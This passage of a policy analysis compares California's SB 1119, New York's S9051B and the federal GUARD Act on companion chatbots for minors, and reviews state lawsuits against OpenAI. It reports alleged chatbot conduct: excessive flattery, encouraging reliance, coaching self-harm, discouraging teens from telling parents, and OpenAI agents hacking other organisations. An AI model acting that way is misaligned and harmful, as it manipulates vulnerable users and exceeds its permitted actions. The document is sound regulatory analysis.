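- The chatbot doesn't carry information from earlier conversations into new ones.
- It doesn't send push notifications.
- A continuous session ends after one hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots ends after two hours a day.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Parents must also be able to block access completely for a child under 16.

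The rule on memory is looser from the age of 16. An operator can store a 16-year-old's conversations so the user can continue them later, provided it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. It can also turn memory on by default if it has effective safeguards to stop memory from weakening its other protections, for example when the chatbot brings up a dangerous subject from an earlier chat. For all minors, the operator can keep information it needs for safety or to remember a user's preferences.

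ChatGPT would need substantial changes to meet these rules. Its memory is currently on for most teenagers with linked accounts, quiet hours are off, and OpenAI lists no daily limit. The two-hour limit would mainly affect the few heavy users, but they could include a student who spends a Sunday working on a history project. The limit applies to each operator separately, so a teenager who reaches it on one service can switch to another.

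SB 1119 also gives teenagers a new reason to link their accounts to a parent's. In ChatGPT today, linking mostly lets a parent add restrictions. Under the new law, a teenager who wants more time with a chatbot, or wants it to remember more, will need a linked parent to allow it. This could lead more teenagers to link accounts, which would let more families receive alerts. It could also lead teenagers to ask an older friend to pose as the parent, because SB 1119 doesn't specify how an operator should check the relationship.

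### What happens in a crisis

The crisis protocol for minors must give a clear referral to a service such as a suicide hotline. If the operator determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a linked parent as soon as practicable and tell the child it is doing so, unless the notice could put the child at risk of serious harm. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, or an equivalent service.

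When there is a credible threat, the law lets an operator choose the hotline connection instead of notifying a parent, even when a parent has linked an account. The bill authors' press release describes parental notice as required. An earlier version, from June, would have required notice within 12 hours. OpenAI's own target of one hour is stricter than either version.

The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot. It must also keep, for at least three years, any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. This makes it less likely that the company will have deleted the evidence by the time a family sues. But a teenager's most private messages will stay on the company's servers for years, and the operator can't delete the teenager's account in the meantime.

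### Flattery, romance and other prohibited conduct

Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children. These include encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating; discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety problem; and attempting to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device.

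Others concern the relationship itself. The chatbot may not:

- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- express or simulate romantic interest
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- use praise or flattery that is excessive for the context
- discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often.

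ChatGPT for Teens already refuses romantic role-play, but it could have trouble with this second group. A prosecutor could argue that it encouraged reliance when it told the Institute's tester there was no need to stop talking to it. The law requires reasonable measures, and OpenAI could answer that one poor reply doesn't prove its measures were unreasonable. A good record of testing and correction may therefore matter more than any single conversation.

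The ban on flattery will be especially hard to apply. It may be kind to call a child's work brilliant when they have just solved their first equation, but saying so about every homework answer is probably excessive. The June version prohibited "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning replies that flattered the user to keep them engaged and impaired their judgement. The final version doesn't require proof of why the chatbot flattered the child, so testers can judge a reply from the conversation alone, though they may still disagree.

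SB 1119 also bars operators from selling children's data they collect through the chatbot and from using the contents of a child's chats to target advertisements, except advertisements related to products the child shows interest in during the same session. Operators can use the data only for limited purposes, such as providing the service and keeping it safe. It is unclear whether training future models counts as providing the service. If it doesn't, OpenAI will have to stop training on Californian teenagers' conversations.

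### Risk assessments, audits and penalties

Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, an operator that allows minors to use it must assess their risk of physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. The operator must explain how it tested for each risk, reduce the risks it finds and publish a child safety policy. Such an assessment might have caught the fall in hotline referrals before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. But operators choose most of their own tests, and weak tests can make a risky product look safe.

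Independent audits are meant to check the operator's account. The first is due by January 1, 2029, and later ones are due every two years. An operator must get an extra audit before making any substantial change that increases the risk to children. The operator's own risk assessment determines whether the risk has increased, so a company that underestimates it can avoid the extra audit.

SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit rules, and the choice between them depended on another bill, AB 1405. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill became law on September 9, so the second version should apply. Under AB 1405, AI auditors must register with the state from 2029 and may not have a financial interest that would impair their independence.

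An auditor under SB 1119 reports on whether the operator has adopted suitable policies and followed them. The report must describe how the operator tested its safeguards, but the auditor doesn't have to repeat the tests. An audit could therefore miss failures like those in ChatGPT's parental alerts. The auditor might find that OpenAI has a written alert procedure, trained reviewers and a one-hour target, without discovering that new accounts were producing no alerts.

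The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general gets a more detailed summary and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The June version would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data and required an annual public report. Without these, outsiders will find it hard to compare companies or notice a problem that several of them share.

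Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032 but must meet the other requirements. The exemption spares small companies a large expense, but revenue is a poor measure of risk. Character.AI, whose platform sold at auction for a little over $32 million, would almost certainly qualify, as would many smaller companion apps. The services most clearly designed to encourage attachment may therefore go unaudited for years, while general assistants from OpenAI and Google are audited.

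Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost a company up to $50 million, and an intentional one up to $150 million.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for them, can sue over violations of the crisis duties, default settings, notices and conduct rules. They can recover their losses and legal costs. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can't sue under SB 1119 simply because an operator skipped an audit or a risk assessment.

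### A 15-year-old without a linked parent

Suppose that in September 2027 a 15-year-old in California opens a general assistant in a browser on a borrowed laptop. The laptop has never had the assistant's app on it, and no parent has linked an account.

The assistant probably counts as a companion chatbot if it can remember earlier chats and talk like a friend. The case is weaker if the user doesn't log in and the operator offers no memory to logged-out users, because the definition requires that a chatbot be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

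The operator receives no age signal from the browser. If she logs in to an account that she also uses on her own phone, the signal from the phone's app may already have established her age. Otherwise the operator has to use the fallback, and under the draft rules it can't just ask for a birth date. Age prediction might be acceptable for an established account if the operator could show that it worked well enough. A new account would provide almost no data for a prediction, so the operator would have to ask for something like a face scan, or treat her as a child until it knew more.

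If it treats her as a child, these duties follow:

| Duty | How it applies to her | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory between chats | Applies, and she can't change it | Whether she can continue an old chat, which the text expressly allows only from age 16 |
| One hour a session, two hours a day | Applies, and she can't change it | How long a break starts a new session, and how to count the time of a user who isn't logged in |
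| Notice that she is talking to AI | Applies, with repeats in long chats | How often the notice must appear |
| Response to an imminent threat of suicide | The operator must offer a direct connection to a crisis line | How certain the operator must be that the threat is real |
| Notice to a parent after serious self-harm | Applies only if practicable | Whether the operator must try to find her parents |
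| Limits on romance, flattery and reliance | Apply | How much praise is excessive |

If a face scan wrongly identifies a minor as 18, she gets the adult version. SB 1119 defines a child by actual age, so her family could argue that the operator still owed her the protections. The operator could answer that it relied on the check the law required. The Digital Age Assurance Act shields companies that rely in good faith on a wrong age signal, but SB 1119 has no similar provision for a wrong face scan. Prosecutors would have to show negligence to collect a penalty, but the provision on family lawsuits doesn't mention negligence, so a court may have to decide whether an honest mistake is enough to make the operator liable.

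If a service doesn't allow minors, its operator only has to determine each user's age and publish how it does so. Anthropic could therefore keep Claude adults-only without building parental controls, but relying on users to state their own age would no longer be enough.

### Objections and the changes they produced

Much of the recorded debate concerns the version of June 25, 2026, which legislators later changed considerably.

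| Subject | June version | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Audits | Every year, for all operators | Every two years, with smaller operators exempt until 2032 |
| Notice to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk of harm | As soon as practicable, or a direct connection to a crisis line instead |
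| Romance and emotional reliance | No specific prohibition | Prohibited |
| Punitive damages | Available | Not listed |

American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that annual assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for small companies. The final version addresses much of this objection, but start-ups still have to check ages. The California Department of Justice estimates that complying with the draft age-check rules would cost operators with the most users an average of about $83,000 in the first year. It expects the relative burden to be heavier for small companies until competition among suppliers lowers prices.

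TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that SB 243 had only just taken effect and that nobody could yet tell whether it worked. It also warned of overlapping duties, such as two sets of reminders for the same teenager. SB 1119 removes much of that overlap by deleting SB 243's rules for minors. TechNet's objection to fixed time limits still applies, since a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork gets the same two-hour limit as a 13-year-old talking to a chatbot that plays a boyfriend. A limit based on the kind of use would fit better, but the operator would have to monitor conversations more closely to apply it.

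The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, answered such complaints by arguing that strict defaults help parents who can't keep up with every new control. The argument is persuasive for memory and notifications, where a bad default can go unnoticed for months. It is less persuasive for teenagers whose parents won't link an account, because nobody can relax the limits for them even when there is a good reason.

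Privacy groups disagree about the age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, withdrew its opposition to changes in the age-signal law after legislators dropped a plan to extend signals to browsers and websites (*A.B. 1856*, 2026). EFF still expects the threat of fines to push operating systems and app stores toward identity documents and face scans, though the Act's protection for good-faith mistakes reduces that pressure. Without signals from browsers, chatbot websites will depend on the fallback, which may require a face scan. Dropping the plan, which EFF welcomed for privacy reasons, could therefore lead to more intrusive checks for people who use chatbots on the web.

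The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) praises the draft rules for the fallback as protecting both privacy and speech. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warns that such checks encourage people to hand over documents and biometric data that thieves could steal, as happened at Discord.

Some child advocates wanted a stricter law. A California teachers' union asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children, and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego wanted language closer to AB 1064. The final text bans simulated romance and claims of a special relationship, but a chatbot can still act as a friend. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for a ban on training models with children's conversations, which the law doesn't expressly include. The law's authors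 describe its protections as some of the toughest in the country, and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks says they negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards".

No one appears to have challenged SB 1119 in court by early December 2026. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google sued in November over a different California law, which restricts personalised feeds for children under 16. They argue that it violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. A ruling against that law wouldn't directly affect chatbots, but a ruling against the age checks in SB 976 could, because SB 1119 uses those checks for users whose age a signal can't establish. Operators might then have no lawful standard for checking ages on the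 web, and the only clear way to comply would be to give every web user the protections meant for children.

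## New York's feature ban and the other state laws

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, regulates chatbots' behaviour directly by banning twelve features for minors and for anyone else whose age the operator hasn't checked. It doesn't require the risk assessments, audits or parental controls that California does, and it takes effect sooner, on January 1, 2027.

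### The earlier New York law

New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots as part of its 2025 state budget. The law took effect on November 5, 2025 and covers AI systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversations, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Operators must look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. According to the New York State Senate's summary, they must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at least once a day and in conversations of more than three hours. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

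A reminder does little to change the conversation. A companion chatbot could tell a 14-year-old once a day that it isn't human and otherwise act as a devoted boyfriend. S9051B bans that behaviour. It leaves the 2025 law in place, so companion services will have to comply with both.

New York's legislature passed S9051B in June 2026 over opposition from technology and business groups. The Assembly vote was unanimous. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, who cited the death of Adam Raine.

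### Which chatbots it covers

The definition in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text of S9051B, covers any generative AI system that converses in writing or sound and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Unlike California's definition, it doesn't require the system to be able to sustain a relationship. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all seem to fit it, although no court has interpreted the wording yet.

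The law exempts chatbots that a company uses internally. It also exempts those offered solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. That condition is hard to meet, because a determined student can often get a maths tutor built on a general language model to talk about a break-up, even if its instructions are to discuss only maths.

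The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business lobby, argued that an earlier version of the bill would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools and "effectively ban minors" from many of them. The signed law doesn't ban minors from any chatbot, but an operator that can't reliably remove the twelve features may decide it is safer to exclude minors.

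### The twelve banned features

The law calls the banned items "unsafe AI companion features". They fall into four groups.

| Kind | Banned features |
| --- | --- |
| Posing as a person | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions; implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure; giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals; deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature; other features simulating companionship or deceiving minors that the attorney general identifies by regulation |
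| Keeping the user engaged | Flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails |
| Remembering personal matters | Using older information about the user's health, well-being or personal life |
| Dangerous content | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; sexually explicit content |

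The bans on dangerous content mostly repeat what companies already tell their models to refuse, but the bans on posing as a person go much further. A chatbot may not suggest that it is "a real or fictional individual or character" who is human, even if the user asks it to. ChatGPT would apparently break this rule by playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson. It could still write a scene about Lincoln, because it would only be describing the character.

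The ban on implying a professional relationship can clearly be used against chatbots that pose as therapists, but it could also apply to a homework assistant that calls itself the student's tutor. The ban on personal opinions covers "prompted or unprompted" ones, so it applies even when the user asks for the chatbot's opinion.

New York's law bars a chatbot from asking about a user's feelings if the question goes "beyond a direct response to a user prompt". This would stop a companion chatbot from opening conversations by asking whether the user had missed it. But the ban is awkward when a teenager writes only that they failed an exam and can't go home, because a good counsellor would ask how they were feeling. The operator could argue that this question responds directly to the message, or have the chatbot ask whether the teenager is safe or has taken anything, which isn't clearly a question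 about emotions. The Youth AI Safety Institute criticised ChatGPT for Teens for asking too few questions like these, and a cautious reading of the law could lead operators to remove more of them.

The law doesn't define flattery, opinion or emotional appeal. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says this leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, calls the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Both may be right, since the vague wording also makes loopholes harder for operators to find.

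California requires only reasonable measures to prevent bad conduct, whereas New York bans providing a feature that produces a banned reply "at any point" in a conversation. An operator's best defence may be that the law bans "design features", and that one stray reply is a malfunction rather than a feature. That defence would be weaker if testers could get the same reply repeatedly.

### The limit on memory

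The limit on memory bars a chatbot from using information about the user's health, well-being or personal life that the user supplied more than twelve hours ago "or in any previous user session". It therefore covers information from an earlier session even if the user supplied it less than twelve hours ago.

| When the user mentioned a personal matter | Can the chatbot use it? |
| --- | --- |
| Two hours ago, in the same session | Yes |
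| Thirteen hours ago, in the same session | No |
| Two hours ago, in an earlier session | No |

The law doesn't define a session. If closing the app ends one, a teenager who mentions a headache at breakfast and then closes the app will have to mention it again at lunch. If a session lasts as long as a conversation thread, the chatbot can use that information at lunch in the same thread, but not the next day.

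New York's law restricts how chatbots use sensitive information about a minor's health, but it doesn't stop operators from storing it. An operator can still keep what a teenager discloses for years, and thieves could still steal it. At the signing, however, Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" of this kind, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The limit does more to prevent attachment than to protect privacy, because a chatbot that can't draw on the user's past troubles is harder to mistake for a close friend.

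Preventing a chatbot from remembering earlier conversations can also be dangerous. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are in a standard packet, the question is alarming only because of Monday's message. The law has no safety exception that would let the chatbot remember that message. California's law does let an operator keep the information it needs for safety.

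The limit might affect parental alerts, particularly those for disordered eating, which are more accurate with several weeks of history. An operator could argue that software monitoring conversations in the background isn't a feature of the chatbot. The attorney general can issue regulations to carry out the law and could settle the question that way.

### How the age check works

S9051B bans the twelve features for any user in New York unless the operator doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used an accepted method to determine whether they are. It doesn't directly order operators to check ages.

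| Situation | Can the operator provide the features? |
| --- | --- |
| The operator knows that the user is a minor | No |
| The operator hasn't checked the user's age | No, even if the user is 40 |
| An accepted check finds that the user is an adult | Yes |
| An accepted check mistakes a minor for an adult | Yes, unless the operator learns the user's real age |

In the final text, the required age check and the "actual knowledge" standard work together, although the Business Council complained that the check contradicts the standard. The check stops an operator from avoiding its duties by never asking about age, while the standard protects an operator that checked properly and got the wrong answer. California's new law defines a child by actual age and gives operators less certainty after an honest mistake.

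An operator could lose that protection if a user later writes that they are 13. Whether one such message amounts to actual knowledge is debatable, but an operator whose chatbot repeated the age back would have trouble denying that it knew.

Operators must use methods that New York permits under its law on addictive social media feeds, and the attorney general can add further rules. Where those rules aren't yet in effect, S9051B sets its own requirements:

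- The method must be reasonable, guard against evasion and keep as little data as reasonably possible.
- The operator can accept a user's stated age only if the user claims to be a minor.
- The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without a government identity document or keep the user anonymous to the operator.
- The operator must delete data it collected for the check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires it to keep them, and can't use them for anything else.

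The self-declaration rule follows from people's incentives, since a teenager who wants the adult version has a reason to lie about being 18, but few adults would pretend to be 15 to get a more restricted chatbot. Under the rule, an adults-only service can't rely on terms of service that bar minors. Anthropic would have to check the ages of Claude's users in New York or remove the twelve features for all of them.

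The law sets no maximum error rate, so it is unclear whether age prediction like ChatGPT's would count as a reasonable method. As in California, someone with a new account would probably have to take a face scan or use the restricted version for a while. For the twelve features, New York in effect requires the protective default that OpenAI promised in 2025.

OpenAI would also need to change its current age-verification process. Persona can keep a selfie or document for up to seven days rather than deleting it "immediately", and OpenAI stores a date of birth or estimated age afterwards. An operator could presumably keep a record that the user had passed, since otherwise it would have to repeat the check at every visit.

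The law protects only users who are physically in New York. A teenager who travels to New Jersey loses its protection while there, and one who uses a VPN in New York may appear to be somewhere else.

### An adult who hasn't proved their age

An ordinary case best shows the effect on adults. A 40-year-old in Buffalo opens a new account with a general assistant in January 2027 and ignores the request to prove her age. She asks it to comment on an essay for an evening class. A week after telling it she had flu, she asks for a running plan.

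| Possible reply | Banned feature it might involve | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This is a brilliant essay" | Flattery | Uncertain, and worse for the operator if the essay is poor |
| "I think the ending is weak" | Personal opinion | Banned on a literal reading |
| "The ending doesn't answer the question in the title" | None | Allowed |
| "Start slowly, since you had flu last week" | Older health information | Banned |
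| "Have you been ill recently?" | None, because it doesn't ask about emotions | Allowed |

The assistant can still help her with both tasks. Criticism that points to something in the essay is usually more useful than praise, and she can mention the flu again. But this is less convenient, and she may get worse running advice if she forgets to mention a recent illness. To get the full version, she would have to prove her age to the operator or a company working for it.

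Under New York's law, a 16-year-old could not use a chatbot's memory even with a parent's consent, whereas California lets a parent with a linked account turn it on. A New York teenager with a chronic illness would have to describe it again in every session, even if the teenager, a parent and a doctor all wanted the chatbot to remember.

ChatGPT for Teens fell short of several of these standards in the Institute's tests, for example by claiming to have personal tastes. From January, New York could treat such replies as unlawful when the user is a known teenager or anyone in the state who hasn't passed an accepted age check.

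### Penalties and the starting date

Only the attorney general can enforce S9051B. Families can't sue under it, but they can still bring product liability claims like the one the Raines have brought in California. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation, order refunds and damages, and impose a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and retraining a model could cost far more than a fine.

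The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a chatbot flatters 1,000 teenagers once a day for 30 days, counting each teenager once gives a maximum penalty of $25 million, while counting each reply gives $750 million. A court could impose much less, but a company deciding how carefully to comply has to consider the higher figure.

Other provisions make it harder to escape liability. Users can't sign away the law's protection by accepting terms of service, and a court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to purposely and unreasonably avoid responsibility. The attorney general must also run a website for complaints. Complaints could help uncover problems with memory or flattery, which parents may notice, but they are less likely to reveal faulty age checks, because a teenager who gets into the adult version is unlikely to complain.

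The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to its text and to Levy and LaCasse. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions an unnamed news report that gave June 1, 2027, and suggests that the governor's approval memo might explain the difference. A memo can't change the text of a law, so January 1 stands unless the legislature amends the law. That gives operators nine weeks from the signing to adapt.

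### A patchwork of state laws

By LaCasse's count, 12 states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026, most recently Hawaii. The laws address quite different risks. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* describes several from 2025. Maine and Utah dealt with chatbots that people might mistake for humans. Nevada and Utah regulated chatbots in mental health services, and Illinois banned AI systems from communicating directly with clients in therapy.

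These narrower laws can protect minors without checking anyone's age, since a rule against chatbots posing as human can apply to every user. But they also cover much less. For example, a rule for therapy settings may not apply to a general assistant that a lonely 15-year-old uses every night for emotional support.

MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes New York's 2026 session as part of a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating particular uses of AI. Gluck considers the new California and New York laws the most comprehensive so far and expects that other states may copy one of them when their legislatures return in 2027. The table compares the two laws with New York's earlier one.

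| | New York, 2025 law | New York, S9051B | California, SB 1119 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | AI that simulates a human relationship | Almost any conversational AI | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| Whom it protects | All users | Known minors and anyone without an accepted age check | Children, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine ages |
| Main requirements | Crisis referrals and reminders | Twelve banned features | Limits on time, memory and conduct, crisis duties, and audits |
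| Role for parents | None | None | Can relax the time and memory limits |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general | Public prosecutors and, for some duties, families |
| Highest penalty | $15,000 a day | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation |
| Start | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Mostly July 1, 2027 |

New York's approach is easier for outsiders to check. Anyone with a test account can ask a chatbot for its opinion or see whether it remembers an illness, while the quality of a risk assessment is visible mostly to the company and its auditor. California's approach is better suited to problems that legislators didn't foresee, since operators have to look for new risks before releasing a product. New York's attorney general can add features to the ban by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

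A company that operates nationally can apply the strictest state rule on each subject everywhere or adjust its chatbot to each state's law. Applying the strictest rules would combine California's two-hour daily limit with New York's bans on flattery and on recalling personal matters. It would also remove some choices that a state deliberately left open, such as a Californian parent's right to turn memory on. Adjusting to each state preserves those choices but requires the company to track where users are. A Californian teenager's assistant, for example, would have to stop recalling personal matters while the teenager was in New York.

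### Suing under older consumer law

States can also act against chatbot companies without passing a new law. Every state has a consumer protection statute that prohibits deceptive business practices, and nine states have used theirs to sue OpenAI. Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, each suing separately in its own courts. They also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

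A deception case depends mainly on whether a company's statements misled consumers. That may be easier to prove than the claim in Raine, where the family has to connect ChatGPT's replies to one boy's death. If OpenAI told parents that its teen protections worked and they often didn't, a state could have a case even if it couldn't show harm to any particular child. But a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. A state would find it harder to bring this kind of claim against a small companion app that never mentions safety than against OpenAI, which publishes detailed rules and help pages.

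Florida's case concentrates on what OpenAI told parents. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's page on parental controls and responds, "Not so." It accuses the company of aiming its safety messages at families while collecting children's data without parental oversight. The state also sued Sam Altman personally, alleging that he chose which features to release. The state objects to ChatGPT's memory on grounds similar to those behind New York's law, arguing that memory was on by default and let the chatbot simulate a personal connection.

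According to KRDO, the suit also alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism" and doesn't require a child's account to be linked to a parent's. The claim about verification is accurate in a narrow sense, because OpenAI asks for proof of age only after its software has flagged an account. But OpenAI had been predicting ages since January, so a court would have to decide whether prediction with an undisclosed error rate counts as a meaningful check. The claim about parents is stronger, because the alerts depend on a link that the teenager can refuse or end.

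Florida's complaint against OpenAI alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13, the minimum age in OpenAI's terms. This is plausible because most 9- to 12-year-olds in Common Sense Media's national survey had used a chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from these children without parental consent. To obey such an order, OpenAI would need to tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old, but it has only described software that separates minors from adults.

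Florida's other demands are broader. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants limits on processing any minor's data without notice, parental consent and a way to opt out. It also wants an end to marketing ChatGPT as safe. In September, the state asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case continues.

### The October suits and OpenAI's reply

The eight October suits allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. In the Institute's crisis tests, ChatGPT for Teens usually did the opposite, but Arizona's allegation could still be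 true of earlier versions or of long conversations that the Institute didn't reproduce.

Arkansas makes the most specific claim about age checks. Relying partly on its own privacy law for children and teenagers, the state accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper age checks and then keeping it too long (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Fixing both problems at once is difficult because a better check usually needs more information. New York's rule that operators delete age data immediately is one answer, though it doesn't cover conversations.

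Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, plus damages and refunds. Like the other states, it also wants restrictions that have little to do with minors. One would ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that the models will act in line with human values. The states connect this demand to incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked other organisations. A court could accept the claims about teenagers and still consider such an order far too broad.

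OpenAI answered both sets of suits by pointing to its existing protections. In its reply to Florida, it cited the teen version, age prediction, the protective default for uncertain cases and tools for parents, and added, "We know pointing to this work will not bring a child back." In October, it said that many other AI products lack ChatGPT's age-specific protections. It also said that users under 18 need a parent's permission, that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that the service reminds users to take breaks (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

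Some of these points are weaker than they look. OpenAI cannot reliably tell whether a parent gave permission, and the Institute's testers rarely saw a break reminder. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it when distressed, and Adam Raine was himself a high school student. The protections do matter in the dispute over deception, because a company with real but imperfect safeguards is in a better position than one that made them up. Much will depend on how confidently OpenAI described them to parents.

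OpenAI also said it wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A settlement with one company doesn't bind its competitors. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to end a trial over teenage social media addiction and settle claims by nearly every state. Meta soon urged its competitors, which were not bound by the agreement, to adopt similar measures. A successful suit against OpenAI would likewise leave teenagers free to switch to another chatbot, unless the threat of similar suits persuaded that chatbot's operator to change too.

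## The GUARD Act and the constitutional limits on age checks

The GUARD Act (S. 3062), a federal bill, would ban all minors nationwide from using AI companions. Neither California nor New York has such a ban. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. The full Senate appears not to have voted on it as of early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

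### What the committee approved

The GUARD Act would require anyone offering an AI companion to the public to make each user open an account and prove that they are an adult. On the day the Act took effect, 180 days after becoming law, operators would have to freeze existing companion accounts until their owners proved that they were adults. Operators would also have to repeat the check periodically.

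An operator could accept an identity document, or the age on a bank, phone or app-store account if the user had shown a document to the company that holds the account. It could also use any other commercially reasonable method that establishes "with reasonable certainty" that the user is an adult. A face scan with a high age cut-off might qualify. A stated birth date would not, and California's age signal probably wouldn't either, because nobody checks the age that a user enters when setting up a phone.

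All chatbots would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are AI and that they don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. They also could not pose as licensed professionals.

The bill would also create two crimes. The first covers a company that offers a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to harm themselves or commit violence. Each crime would carry a fine of up to $250,000. Breaking the rules on age checks, disclosures or companions would carry a civil penalty with the same maximum. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation but could not seek the penalties, and families would gain no new right to sue.

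The committee rewrote the whole bill before approving it. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both versions.

| Subject | Original version | Committee version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must prove their age | Users of every chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Reminder that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
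| Sexual offence | Offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or gives them certain erotic material |
| Self-harm offence | Covers encouragement of users of any age | Covers minors only |
| Who can commit the offences | Designers, developers and operators | Companies that make a chatbot public |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

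Most importantly, the committee dropped the bill's requirement that ordinary chatbots check ages. Medill News Service (2026) reported after the vote that all chatbots would have to do so, but only the original bill required this. The committee also limited the self-harm offence to cases involving minors, so it would not cover cases like those of the adults whose families are suing OpenAI alongside the Raines.

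### Where an assistant becomes a companion

How much the bill would restrict depends on its definition of an AI companion. The chatbot must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user. It must also do at least one of these things:

- persistently reply in ways that suggest affection for or attachment to the user
- take part in interactions that involve "emotional disclosures from the user"
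- present a persistent identity or character and hold itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

Suppose a 16-year-old asks a general assistant for help with chemistry and mentions that she is dreading tomorrow's exam. The assistant asks how she is feeling, and she replies that she can't sleep and is scared of disappointing her parents. Her reply is an emotional disclosure, so the assistant is a companion if it has also simulated an emotional interaction. If "sustained" applies to interactions as well as relationships, one sympathetic question is almost certainly not enough. If it applies only to relationships, a court could find a single exchange enough.

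| What the chatbot does | Is it an AI companion? |
| --- | --- |
| Explains the chemistry and nothing else | No |
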